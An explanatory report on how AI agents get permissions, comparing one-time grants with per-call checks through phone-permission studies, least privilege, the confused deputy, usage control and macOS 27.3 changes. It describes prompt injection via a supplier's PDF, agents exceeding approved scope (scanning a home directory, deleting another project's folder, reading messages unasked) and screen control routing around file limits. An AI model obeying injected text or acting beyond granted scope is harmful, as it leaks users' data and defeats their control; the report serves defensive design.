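# Per-call permission checks and one-time permission grants for AI agents

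## How apps get permission and what changes with AI agents

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it call tools and carry out a task over many steps. The permission system is the part of that software that determines what the agent may do with the user's files and accounts. With a one-time grant, the user gives permission when installing the agent or connecting an account to it, and that permission lasts until someone withdraws it. The system can also use per-call checks, making a new decision before each operation runs. Developers of phone operating systems faced the same choice years before agents existed, and agent builders have borrowed heavily from the permission systems that phones ended up with.

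Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email the total to an accountant. The agent starts with a tool call, which is a request to run one operation with particular arguments. In this case, the call searches the mailbox for "invoice" within a range of dates. The result comes back as text. The agent opens the attachments, may also check a shared folder for invoices that weren't emailed, adds up the amounts, finds the accountant's address, and makes a final tool call to send the message. The mailbox, folder and address book may be run by three different companies, but one agent can work with all of them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools.

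The model produces each output from the text in its context window, which includes the user's request, the tool results and the full wording of every invoice. If a supplier's PDF contains a line asking for copies of all invoices to be sent to another address, the model may act on it. This is an example of prompt injection, which is text in a file, web page or tool result that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. A one-time grant of mailbox access doesn't prevent this, because the user has already allowed the agent to send mail.

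### From install-time lists to runtime prompts

Android originally used a one-time grant. The developer listed the permissions an app needed in a file packaged with the app, and the user saw this list on the last page before installation. The user could either accept the whole list or cancel the installation, and saw no permission prompts later. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, including ones for reading the address book and sending text messages.

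In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether people read and understood the list of permissions on an app's installation page. They surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps. In a laboratory, they also watched 25 others install apps on their own phones, without telling them that the study was about security. In each group, about 17% looked at the permissions. In the laboratory group, 42% did not know that the installation page listed permissions. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows.

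That last figure reflects somewhat strict scoring, since an answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. Just over half of the answers contained at least one correct option. But the mistakes matter for consent. Android displayed the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls. The list did work for a minority, as a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a particular occasion when permissions had made them cancel an installation.

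By 2015, Apple's iOS was prompting people when an app first tried to use certain data, such as location or contacts. Android adopted the same model with version 6.0 late that year. In *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions*, Lake (2015) told developers that people would no longer have to accept a list of permissions before installing an app, and that an app could ask for each permission when it needed it. *Delaying Informed Consent* (2019) points out that people could also run a reduced version of an app and grant permissions as they went along.

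Phones later gave users more choices. iOS 13 introduced one-time access to location in 2019, and The Next Web's *Google introduces one-time location access for apps in Android 11* (2020) reported that Google had previewed the same option for location, microphone and camera in February 2020. According to Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions*, a permission granted "Only this time" lasts while the app is on screen and for a short period afterwards, or longer if the app has started a visible background service. Android treats two refusals as permanent, and it resets an app's sensitive permissions if nobody opens the app for a few months. Users can now choose roughly between always, once and never. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found the same choices in some of the 21 proposed agent permission systems it surveyed.

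Android checks an app's permission each time the app accesses protected data, and Google tells developers to do the same before every operation that needs permission. But the user only decides once whether to grant it. Later checks look up that decision, so they are only as good as the decision is at the time of the check.

### Whether a first answer predicts the later ones

Apps request access to protected resources too often for a phone to prompt the user each time. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week and logged 27 million such requests. Three quarters came when the user had no sign that the app was running, mostly with the screen off. Apps made 213 requests per person per hour, or about one every 20 seconds, for just 12 sensitive permissions, including location, text messages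 and browser history. Fewer than half of these sensitive requests exposed sensitive data, but even those were far too many to ask about.

At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots from moments when an app had used one of these permissions and asked whether they would have blocked it. Participants would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests, most commonly because the app did not seem to need the data for what it was doing. They would have blocked 29% of requests from apps they could see and 43% from apps they could not, so their answers depended on the circumstances of the request as well as the type of data.

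If circumstances matter, a remembered answer will sometimes be wrong. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) measured how often in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*. They followed 131 people for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone picked a recent access to sensitive data and asked whether the person would have permitted it. This produced 4,224 answers. To simulate the first-use model, the researchers applied each person's first answer for a given app and permission to that person's later prompts for the same pair, and counted how often it matched the answers the person actually gave.

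The median agreement was 84%, compared with 25% for the old install-time model, which in effect allows everything. Slightly over half of the participants allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, and their first answer was right 93% of the time. The other 47% varied their answers with the situation, and their first answer was right only 64% of the time. Asking this second group again whenever an app became visible or invisible did not help. The errors included slightly more unwanted access than unwanted refusals.

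Wijesekera and colleagues consider their figure for the first-use model an upper bound, because real Android prompts often appear when the app is not yet reading any sensitive data, and the user's answer then applies later when it is. A bigger problem, in the other direction, is that refusing had no consequences for the participants, who wanted to refuse 60% of the requests. The phone had already released the data, and saying no did not break any feature.

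People refuse permissions much less often when the decision is real. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, recorded about 36,000 actual permission decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, and only 16.7% were refusals. A system that granted every request would have matched about 83% of those decisions. Cao and colleagues recorded answers to Android's own prompts and changes in the settings menu, while the earlier study also asked about background accesses that would never have produced a prompt, so the two samples differ. Even so, the 25% score for install-time permissions probably makes them look worse than they were in practice.

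The larger study, by Cao and colleagues, gives better evidence on timing. When participants were asked at installation which permissions an app would request, most guesses were wrong, typically because they expected requests that never came. Once the app was running, participants expected 72% of the requests they received, and they refused unexpected requests more than twice as often as expected ones. People evidently judge a request better when they can see what it is for. After 24% of their grants, participants said they would have preferred to grant the permission temporarily.

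### Three assumptions that agents break

Both phone models depend on properties of ordinary apps. According to *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), install-time permissions rely on the developer knowing beforehand which resources the app will need, and runtime prompts rely on the app needing only a handful of them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a third property, that the code in conventional software fixes which operations can follow which and keeps that logic separate from untrusted data.

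Nobody can list the resources for the invoice task in advance. The invoices may be in the mailbox, in a shared folder or behind a supplier's login page, and the agent has to look to find out which. It could then read the PDFs on the user's own machine or upload them to an online service that extracts the figures. Either way, the accountant receives the right total, but uploading them discloses every invoice to another company. Zhou and Zhang use a similar example, a report that an assistant can prepare locally or through a hosted service, and conclude that finishing the task does not show that the agent stayed within its authority. The initial grant has to let the agent explore without also allowing every action it might then consider.

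Because an app's code was fixed, a permission grant had a fairly stable meaning. Permission to read location covered whatever the developer had written, which might include advertising that the user would dislike, but it did not change from day to day. Under the old Android model, Lake notes, an update that added permissions could not install until the user had accepted them. An agent, by contrast, works out its next step from a mixture of instructions and retrieved text, so its behavior can change because it opened a different attachment, with no new version for anyone to review.

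The assumption about numbers is less straightforward, because phone apps also use their permissions often. The 2015 study counted hundreds of sensitive requests an hour. Prompts are tolerable on phones because one answer covers all of an app's requests for a type of data. Wijesekera and colleagues estimated that asking this way would have produced about 12 prompts per person over their whole study. An agent's requests are harder to group. For the invoice task, it matters which messages the agent reads, which file it attaches and who receives the result. A grant's scope is the set of operations, objects and recipients it covers. Asking the user about each combination would take longer than emailing the accountant by hand, but a single question about "mail" would leave what the user has agreed to as vague as the install-time list did.

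Wu and colleagues think one-time grants could still suit agents at the step of connecting an account, where the user knows which service is involved and the question does not change from task to task. They also gave data-sharing scenarios to 205 participants who were pretending to train a personal assistant, and found that people's choices tended to stay consistent within a given context. The scenarios were hypothetical, so they have the same weakness as the hypothetical phone prompts. But the finding suggests that a remembered answer could work reasonably well for an agent if the system could tell when the context had changed.

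### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Security engineers use the principle of least privilege to decide how much access to grant. Saltzer and Schroeder named it in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, a program should run with the smallest set of privileges its job requires. For the invoice task, that might mean reading this month's messages with invoices attached, looking up one address and sending one message to it, but a typical mailbox connection lets the agent read everything and write to anyone.

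Agent builders often leave that gap open because an agent can use a tool or a piece of data only if it knows that it exists. Wu and colleagues observe that designers therefore tend to expose everything and let the model choose. The principle itself also falls short for agents, because what a job requires depends on how the agent does it. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent can choose among plans that need different resources and disclose different information. A system could give an agent only the privileges its chosen plan needs and still have let it choose a needlessly intrusive plan.

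Even when a program's permission is narrow, the program can use it on behalf of the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so engineers gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and a user who had learned the name of the billing file gave that name. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

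The compiler had the right to write to the billing file, and it used that right on behalf of a user who had no right to the file. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the person running it, with no way to express which one it was using for a given write. He did not blame the code, which had been correct until the engineers added the extra permission. A program is a confused deputy when someone else gets it to use its authority for their own ends. Hardy preferred to have the user give the compiler a capability instead of a file name. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, so a user with no right to the billing file would have had no such reference to give.

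An agent with a mailbox fits the description closely. The supplier who wrote the line in the PDF has no right to the user's other invoices, but the agent can read them all and send them anywhere. A permission system that checks only whether the agent may send mail will allow this, as happened at Tymshare. The agent is in one respect worse off than the compiler, which received the file name in a place reserved for file names, where nothing could redirect it to a different job. An agent has no such separation. Michael and Roesner note that agents unavoidably mix up instructions and data. Narrowing the agent's privileges helps only if the limits cover the arguments of the call. An agent that may send mail only to the accountant cannot forward the invoices to a stranger, whatever instructions the PDF contains.

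### Four things to trust or distrust

An agent, its tools, the content it reads and the user's instruction can each fail separately, but people often treat them as one thing when they discuss whether to trust the agent.

An agent can misread a request or invent a fact even when no one is attacking it. Of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, 15 defined a threat model. Ten of those were designed for a well-meaning but fallible agent, six protected against malicious third-party tools, two protected against outside data alone, and one protected against the company providing the agent. Some systems covered more than one adversary, so these counts overlap.

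A tool can cause an agent to disclose personal data unnecessarily even when the agent works as intended. Wu and colleagues give the example of a travel-booking tool that instructs the agent to include a passport number for a domestic flight, which does not need one. The agent complies because it relies on the tool for the booking requirements. Such an instruction may be malicious, but a bug or a vaguely worded description can lead to the same disclosure.

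An agent would be useless if the content it reads couldn't influence what it does. It needs the invoices, for example, to calculate the total. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between informing a decision and authorizing one. A company directory that the organization trusts may supply the address of a recipient the user has already chosen, and a retrieved document may supply figures. Neither can approve sending the figures to anyone else, however official its wording looks.

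The user's instruction carries authority, but it rarely specifies every detail. The address book may contain two accountants. "This month's invoices" could mean the ones that arrived this month or the ones due for payment, and a user who asks for the total may or may not want the invoices attached. Even a careful agent, with no malicious tools or documents involved, can therefore do something the user never agreed to. More secure tools would not prevent this, and in some cases the agent can only find out what the user meant by asking.

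If a message with all the invoices reaches a stranger, the record of the tool call looks much the same whichever of the four went wrong. A permission system usually has to act on the call before anyone knows the cause, so it is useful to have one term, out-of-scope action, for any action beyond what the user authorized, whatever the cause.

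## Choosing what one grant covers and how long it lasts

A permission system can recognize an out-of-scope action only if someone has defined the scope. For the invoice task, the user could let the agent use the shared folder indefinitely, for the morning, until the accountant has the total, or for one file at a time. These choices differ in the unit of permission, meaning how much of the agent's activity one decision covers. The six main candidates are the installation, the session, the task, the single call, the single data item, and the current state of the context window.

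Products often use different scopes and durations for different actions. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code reads files without approval. If the user approves a file edit and chooses "don't ask again", that answer lasts until the session ends. For a shell command, the same answer is permanent but narrower, applying only to that command in that project directory.

### What each unit lets the agent reach

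A user who grants permission when installing an agent or connecting an account knows which company made the agent and which services it will use, but has not yet given it a task. The user decides once per account, and the agent can then reach everything the connection covers, including files added years later, until the user disconnects it.

A session is one continuous period of work with the agent. When it starts, the user usually knows the first job but not what will follow. A session grant often gives the agent access to as much data as an installation grant does and limits only how long that access lasts. The user has to make one decision per session.

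A task grant starts with a request and ends when the agent delivers the result or gives up. The user knows the purpose and often the recipient, so one decision can cover this month's invoices and one accountant. Because the agent has to look around first, Zhou and Zhang suggest staged authorization, in which the user first permits limited exploration and the agent asks for more access only if no adequate plan fits the existing grant. For the invoices, exploration could mean listing file names without opening the files. The end of a task can be unclear, as when the user adds "and last month's too".

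A single-call grant ends when the call returns, and the next call needs another decision. The exact tool and arguments are available for each decision, but nobody knows at that point how the agent will use the result. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds a sensitive file, compresses it and tries to email the archive, which would look like an ordinary attachment to a person who saw only the last call.

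A data-item grant lets the agent open one file, message or contact any number of times until the task ends or the item changes. The user decides once per item and can judge it by its name and owner, but permission to read a file doesn't determine who else may receive it.

A grant can also cover one context window, in which case the system decides what the agent may do next from what the model has already read. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), for example, lets an agent have at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three without starting again from an empty context window must work under supervision, such as human approval. The invoice agent has all three once it opens a supplier's PDF. Meta suggests letting a similar email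 agent send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. A grant for one context window ends when the agent reads the wrong kind of content, so the number of decisions depends on what it reads.

To apply a rule like this, the system needs its own record of what the agent has read. On long tasks, agent software replaces older text in the context window with a summary. In *SemaClaw*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source agent framework that does this when the context reaches 75% of the model's limit. They warn that a summary can silently drop a constraint the user set earlier, so SemaClaw reinserts its standing rules afterwards. The system also shouldn't clear its record when the text is summarized, because an instruction planted in a PDF could survive in the summary.

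### The invoice task in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. The shared folder holds 2,400 files, 12 of which are this month's invoices. Filtering by date leaves 40 files. The agent opens 16 of them, finds that four are delivery notes, and later reopens four invoices to check a figure. It makes 24 calls: two searches, 20 reads, one address lookup and one email. These involve 19 data items: the 16 files, the folder's list of names, the accountant's address and the outgoing message. The user repeats the job every month and personally makes every decision.

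| Unit | Files the agent may read | When the grant ends | Decisions in the first month | Decisions in a year |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Installation | 2,400 | The user disconnects the folder | 1 | 1 |
| Session | 2,400 | The session closes | 1 | 12 |
| Task | 40 | The email goes out | 1 | 12 |
| Single call | 16, one at a time | The call returns | 24 | 288 |
| Single data item | 16, added one by one | The task ends | 19 | 228 |
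| Context window state, added to an installation grant | 2,400 | Free use of email ends when the agent opens a supplier's invoice | 2 | 13 |

The installation grant exposes 2,388 files that the job doesn't need. A task grant reduces that to 28 but requires 11 more decisions a year. Single-call grants reduce it to four but require 276 more decisions than task grants. Most of the benefit comes from the date filter. If the files had unreliable dates, a task grant would have to cover most of the folder or miss some invoices.

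File counts also leave out the most dangerous step, which is sending the email. A session grant protects the folder between sessions, but not against a malicious PDF that the agent opens during one. The context rule leaves all 2,400 files readable, but it requires a decision before the agent sends the email that would leak the other invoices.

### The case for deciding once

People can review a one-time grant before the agent acts. A company's security staff can read the list of permissions, compare it with their rules and reject the product. The grant also makes the agent's behavior more predictable, because a call that worked last month will not stop this month to wait for approval.

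One-time grants matter most when the user is away. *How to Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a security app that deletes the text messages on a stolen phone. A prompt would be useless because the owner no longer has the phone. An invoice job that runs overnight has the same problem, because the user isn't there to answer. One-time grants also rarely interrupt people, which leaves them more attention for the questions that remain.

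Wu and colleagues noted that a one-time grant suits connecting an account particularly well. The connection can also limit what every later grant covers. For example, a user might connect one folder with read-only access instead of a whole drive. How long a grant lasts and how much it covers are separate choices, and permanent permission to email one accountant is safer in most respects than permission to email anyone for an hour.

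Felt and colleagues nevertheless treated install-time warnings as a last resort. They objected to how the phone asks for the one-time grant, because installation screens get in the way, look alike and resemble the license agreements that people ignore. They assigned mechanisms to 83 smartphone permissions and gave install-time warnings to only 6%. Another 16% needed prompts while the app was running, and 23% could use controls that are already part of the user's work, such as a photo picker. They wanted the phone to grant the remaining 55% automatically, because the user could easily undo the action or abuse would merely be annoying.

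### The case for deciding more finely

A one-time grant goes wrong when the agent uses a permission for something the user did not have in mind. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to answer a product inquiry and chooses "Always Allow" for a search tool so that it can find prices. The agent later uses the same tool to search the user's whole home directory, which the system allows because it checks only the tool's name.

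Li and colleagues examined 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. Of the 1,435 tool calls, 291 crossed a boundary, meaning they went beyond what the user had previously authorized. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another. "Always Allow" caught none of the 291, which follows from how it works. The more useful finding is how often calls crossed a boundary, about a fifth of the time. However, the researchers used their own definition of a boundary, and some of these calls may have been what the developer wanted.

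Their alternative, ConLeash, compares each call with earlier approvals on four points: where the input comes from, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what the call does, such as reading or writing. A call is within an approved scope only if it is no broader on any of the four. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 crossings, which means about six questions per session, not counting false alarms, compared with 29 if the developer had approved every call.

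Finer grants also limit what an attacker gains by manipulating the agent. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) recommends that a credential for summarizing a customer's open support tickets should not work for refunding the customer's last order. But finer grants require someone to describe the limits correctly. ConLeash, for instance, cannot express "allow for today", which a user might well want.

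### Deciding again while access continues

Access to a folder can last for hours, and the reasons for allowing it can disappear in that time. Park and Sandhu developed a general model for this problem in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004). They observed that access control research had long treated a right as something that exists whether or not anyone is using it, and that permits repeated access until someone revokes it. A one-time grant works this way. In their usage control (UCON) model, the system decides whether a right exists when someone attempts access, and it can repeat the decision while the access continues.

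A UCON decision can depend on three types of requirement. Authorizations compare attributes of the subject seeking access with those of the object, such as a person's clearance and a document's classification. Obligations are things someone has to do, such as accepting a license. Conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day. For a subject *s*, an object *o* and a right *r*, the basic authorization rules before and during access are:

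- allowed(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ preA(ATT(*s*), ATT(*o*), *r*)
- stopped(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(*s*), ATT(*o*), *r*)

ATT stands for the attributes, preA is the test before access, and onA is the test during access. Under the first rule, the system allows access only if preA succeeds, though other requirements may apply. Under the second, it stops access whenever onA fails.

The access itself can change the attributes. Park and Sandhu give the example of an object that up to ten people may use at once. When an eleventh person arrives, the system lets them in and raises the count to 11. The ongoing test now fails, and the system cuts off whoever started earliest. If the system recorded each person's last activity instead of their starting time, it could cut off whoever had been idle longest.

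The state of an agent's context window fits this model well. Opening a supplier's PDF could change an attribute of the agent from "has read no outside content" to "has read outside content". A check on that attribute could then end the agent's permission to send email without ending its access to the folder.

Ongoing tests are less useful for actions that finish instantly. The system can cut off access to a folder while the agent is halfway through it, but it can't stop an email that has already been sent, so only a test before sending can block the email. Park and Sandhu also leave open how often the ongoing test should run, and an agent can do a lot between two tests.

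*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) calls UCON the closest ancestor of its approach, but notes that UCON was not designed for a subject that chooses its own operations, or for effects in other people's systems. UCON decides only whether a particular use may continue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) extends this idea with a system that repeatedly works out how much freedom to act the current evidence justifies.

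### Checking again without asking again

An approval is an explicit yes from a person, but software can check permission on every call without having to ask the person again each time.

Park and Sandhu illustrate the difference with a license agreement. In one version, the user has to accept the license at every request. In another, the system checks at every request whether the user has registered, and shows the license only to those who haven't, so each user is asked only once. Someone other than the person seeking access can also meet an obligation, as when a parent agrees to a child's membership. A user who approves an agent's call plays the same role as the parent.

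Zhou and Zhang apply the same reasoning to agents. Several calls may carry out one decision by the user, so a new call within the scope of that decision needs no new approval. In the invoice example, the user could approve reading this month's files and sending one email to the accountant. The system would then make 24 checks without asking again. If the agent tried to upload the PDFs to an online service, the check would fail and the system would have to refuse or ask, because the user had not approved that recipient.

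Checks of this type can take very little time. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built a checker that added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds per action compared with a simpler one. ConLeash's rules took 8.2 milliseconds, but it first used a language model to describe each call, which took 4.69 seconds. The objection that per-call checks are too slow therefore applies mainly to approvals and to checks that need a model.

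People may also be more willing to grant lasting permission if its scope is narrow. In a study of 16 people by Li and colleagues, participants chose "Always Allow" in 46% of their decisions when it applied to a limited scope, and in 13% when it applied to a whole tool. ConLeash then allowed 42% of calls without a prompt because an existing approval covered them.

Reusing an approval is safe only if the check compares it with the exact action. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12, the approval did not cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval still applied after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. Santos-Grueiro accepts standing permissions like "Allow Always" if the system has recorded a scope that covers the operation's full input and uses that scope to decide whether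 each exact action is permitted. "Always allow email" fails this test because it specifies no recipient or attachment for the check to compare.

Choosing what one grant covers can be hard. In a permission prompt that Anthropic shows for Claude Code, the agent wants to run `npm test`, and the user can approve it once or choose not to be asked again for `npm test *`. The command runs whatever test script the project currently contains, so an agent that is also allowed to edit the project can change what this seemingly specific approval lets it do.

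A check can also go wrong by combining parts of different approvals. Santos-Grueiro describes a user who approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves on to version 8, and the user approves the change again but then withdraws the second approval. A system that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval that names the current version will find both and allow the change, although no live approval covers version 8. The check has to find one approval that meets every requirement.

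### Matching the unit to the action

Felt and colleagues first ask whether the user can easily undo an action, and then how much harm its abuse would do. Both questions also apply to agents. For payments, deletions and permission changes, Stack Overflow recommends human approval or a firm rule, and warns against confirmations the model can satisfy by producing the right words.

Reading is harder to classify because nobody can undo a disclosure, but reading a file does little harm while the agent has no way to pass the contents on. The frequency of an action also matters, because a person would have to answer every per-call check. An agent that sends hundreds of routine replies a day needs a standing grant with tight limits on recipients and content, even though it can't take the messages back.

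The table applies these considerations to the units a person approves. The system should still check every call against the approved scope.

| Action | Reversibility | Sensitivity | Frequency | Suitable unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting a folder or mailbox | The user can end future access | Depends on the account | Once | Installation, with the narrowest access the service offers |
| Editing drafts that have saved earlier versions | Easy to undo | Low | Very frequent | Session |
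| Reading this month's invoices | Cannot undo disclosure | Moderate | Many times in one task | Task |
| Opening a payroll or medical file | Cannot undo disclosure | High | Rare | Single data item |
| Emailing the total to the accountant | Cannot undo | Moderate | Once per task | Task, with a fixed recipient |
| Sending private data to a new recipient after reading outside content | Cannot undo | High | Occasional | Context window state, with a new approval |
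| Making a payment, deleting a database or changing permissions | Difficult or impossible to undo | High | Rare | Single call |

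## Giving an agent its own identity and limits in the operating system

A user can choose a narrow grant only if some software can enforce it. On a computer or phone, the operating system is the obvious candidate, because programs have to go through it to open a file or contact another program, and a line in a PDF that misleads the model doesn't change the operating system's rules. Those rules apply to principals, the identities to which a system assigns permissions. For a long time the principals on a personal computer were the people with accounts on it, and apps became principals later. An agent that chooses its own actions doesn't fit either category well.

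### Why an agent inherits the user's authority

When someone starts a program, the operating system runs it under that person's account. Each time the program tries to open a file, the system checks whether the account may open it. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) explains that on the Mac, a note-taking app could read all of the user's email because every app ran with the same privileges as the mail program, which needs that access. The rules were good at keeping people out of each other's files but too coarse to separate different kinds of information belonging to the same person.

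Under these rules, if a user starts an agent to total some invoices, the agent can also open the user's tax returns, photos and saved messages. So can any script the agent writes and runs, because the script runs under the same account. In Hardy's story, engineers decided to let the compiler write to the system directory, whereas the agent gets its authority without anyone deciding to grant it.

Apple dealt with part of the problem by making the app a principal as well. According to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, since macOS 10.15 an app has needed the user's consent to access files in the Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders, in iCloud Drive and on network volumes. The account must have permission to open the file, and the user must also have approved that app, so a photo editor that doesn't need the Documents folder can be kept out of it.

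Permissions granted to a whole app limit an agent much less than they limit ordinary software. Suppose an agent app opens the user's message history. The developer may have written code that indexes messages at first launch, the user may have asked what time dinner was, the model may have guessed that messages would help with an unrelated task, or a web page may have contained an instruction to read them. In all four cases, the same program requests the same file under the same account, so the operating system cannot distinguish the developer's code from the model's choice. As *Apple Fortifies macOS Full Disk Access Against AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) describes, an app with broad file access can then act on its own without causing a new prompt, because its actions stay within what the user has already authorized.

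A coding agent often runs inside a terminal app, and macOS normally treats the agent's file access as the terminal's. In *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS*, Moren (2026) lists Terminal among three apps on his laptop that have unrestricted access to the disk. He gave Terminal this access because he trusts it from long experience. An agent he started in Terminal would have the same access, even though no permission prompt had ever mentioned the agent.

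### What Full Disk Access opens

Full Disk Access is a macOS permission that lifts most folder limits for one app. Apple created it about eight years ago, mainly for backup programs, which have to copy everything. Apple said in a statement on 2 October 2026 that the permission exposes files, mail, messages and browsing history, and that some developers were using it in ways that put people at risk without their full understanding (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*).

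Developers often have no narrower permission to ask for. Tsai writes Mac software, and all but one of his apps use Full Disk Access. His spam filter needs the user's mail but not their messages or browser history, yet the permission covers all three. An app also can't request Full Disk Access through a standard dialog, as it can for contacts. It has to send the user to a page deep in System Settings and supply its own instructions, so most of what the user reads at this point comes from the app's developer, who may not be honest. Afterwards, the user can't see what the app did with its access. Tsai asks how he would know if an app that requested access to read mail then tampered with the backups.

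Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* quotes a report that macOS 27 moved the database of the user's privacy settings, so that an app with Full Disk Access can no longer edit it to give itself more permissions. The report also found that macOS 27 had begun protecting the data folders of a hand-picked set of apps. Such a list protects only the apps that someone thought to include. In the report, Terminal could no longer open Firefox's folder but could still open a password manager's folder beside it.

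Apple's statement came shortly after a dispute about Meta's AI agent, Muse. The journalist Jason Aten had written in *Inc.* that Muse read his private messages without being asked, and he maintained that he had not given it Full Disk Access. The developer Jeff Johnson, whom Tsai quotes, recorded what happens when Muse first runs on a clean copy of macOS. Muse opens the right page of System Settings, but the user has to turn on the permission by hand. Johnson pointed out that if Muse could read the message database without that permission, macOS would have a serious unknown flaw. Tsai thinks that Aten turned the permission on and either forgot or didn't understand what it did. Moren thinks it is unclear exactly how it happened.

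Tsai's explanation is more likely, and it is more worrying for permission design than a software flaw, which could be fixed. It would mean that a technology journalist took several deliberate steps to give an agent access to his messages, and was then surprised that it had read them. Several commentators thought the episode prompted Apple's announcement, but Apple gave a more general reason. It expected the risks of this level of access to grow substantially as agents became more capable and autonomous, and it promised controls that would require "very explicit user action". Chen's article reported that the controls were already in force, but they first appeared six weeks later, in a test version.

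### Choosing folders in the macOS 27.3 betas

The second beta of macOS 27.3, released on 16 November 2026, changed how users give apps access to protected files (Tsai, 2026, *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*). When the user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button is "Choose Folders", which gives the app only the protected folders the user selects. To give it the whole disk, the user has to choose to bypass the system's protections, click a separate red button for each type of data the app could reach, turn the access on, enter a password and confirm once more. An app with full access carries a permanent warning sign in the settings.

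This is an improvement for the invoice task, because the user could let the agent into the folder where the Mail app keeps its messages and leave the browser history closed. But access still covers the whole folder, so the agent could read ten years of email to find one month's invoices. It could also change or delete messages, because there is no read-only option. Tsai wants one both as a user, who would share data more willingly if an app couldn't damage it, and as a developer, who would rather not ask for more access than he needs.

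In that beta, an app also could not tell macOS which folders it wanted or find out which it had received. The third beta seems to address the first problem. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) reports that a feature called Private Folders lets an app request particular sensitive folders instead of the whole disk. According to *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app* (Neto, 2026), the resulting prompt warns that the app will be able to read, delete, change and export everything in the folder, and that future messages will be accessible too. The prompt also gives the number of emails or messages there and the date of the oldest. Network volumes and removable disks have their own prompts. All of this could change before the final release.

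A number and a date are more concrete than the permission names that so few Android users understood. The warning about future messages also makes it unusually clear that a user who gives a one-time grant is agreeing to share mail that hasn't been written yet. The prompt still can't show what the agent will do with that mail.

People who have already granted access won't see the new screens by default. Apple told developers that existing permissions would stay in effect, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, confirms that the changes apply only to new requests. Someone who turned on Full Disk Access for an agent in September without understanding it therefore keeps that grant, and won't see the new explanation unless they remove the app and add it again. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*,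 reports that the beta keeps a list of apps with full access in the menu bar, which may remind them. Makers of backup software can apply for an entitlement, a special right that Apple issues to an app, to keep the older, simpler procedure for new customers.

### How screen control gets around limits on files

An agent that can operate the Mail app doesn't need permission to open the mail folder. Macs have long had a permission, called Accessibility, that lets assistive software such as screen readers read what is on the screen and press buttons in other apps. Automation tools and agents used it too. Apple renamed it "Device Control and Data Access" during the macOS 27 betas. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes a 9to5Mac report that by version 27.2 this one permission let an app view and send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard,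 record the screen and control any other app.

The 27.3 beta splits the old Accessibility setting in two. One of the new settings keeps that name and is meant for assistive technology. The other, "System & App Protection Override", is for automation tools and lets the user choose which apps a tool may control, for instance Mail but not Messages. Tsai (2026), in *System & App Protection Override*, had instead expected the split to separate reading from controlling, and found the result confusing. In the beta, the Accessibility page still carried the warning that an app could "control apps as if they were you".

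An agent that controls the screen can get around file limits because macOS checks the permissions of the app that opens a file, not those of the agent controlling the app. When the agent clicks on a message, Mail opens the file, and macOS allows this because Mail is authorized to read its own data. Mail has become the agent's confused deputy. Tsai accordingly notes that an app with the override but without Full Disk Access can still reach some of the protected data indirectly. According to Apple's support document, which Viticci quotes, an app that bypasses the protections under the unrestricted version of the setting can access all of the user's data, see every window, even in the background, and capture every keystroke.

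Picking individual apps limits this, but how much depends on which apps the user picks, and even three can give an agent access to nearly the whole machine. Control of a calculator gives the agent very little, but control of a web browser gives it access to every site where the user is logged in, and control of a terminal lets it run commands with whatever access the terminal has.

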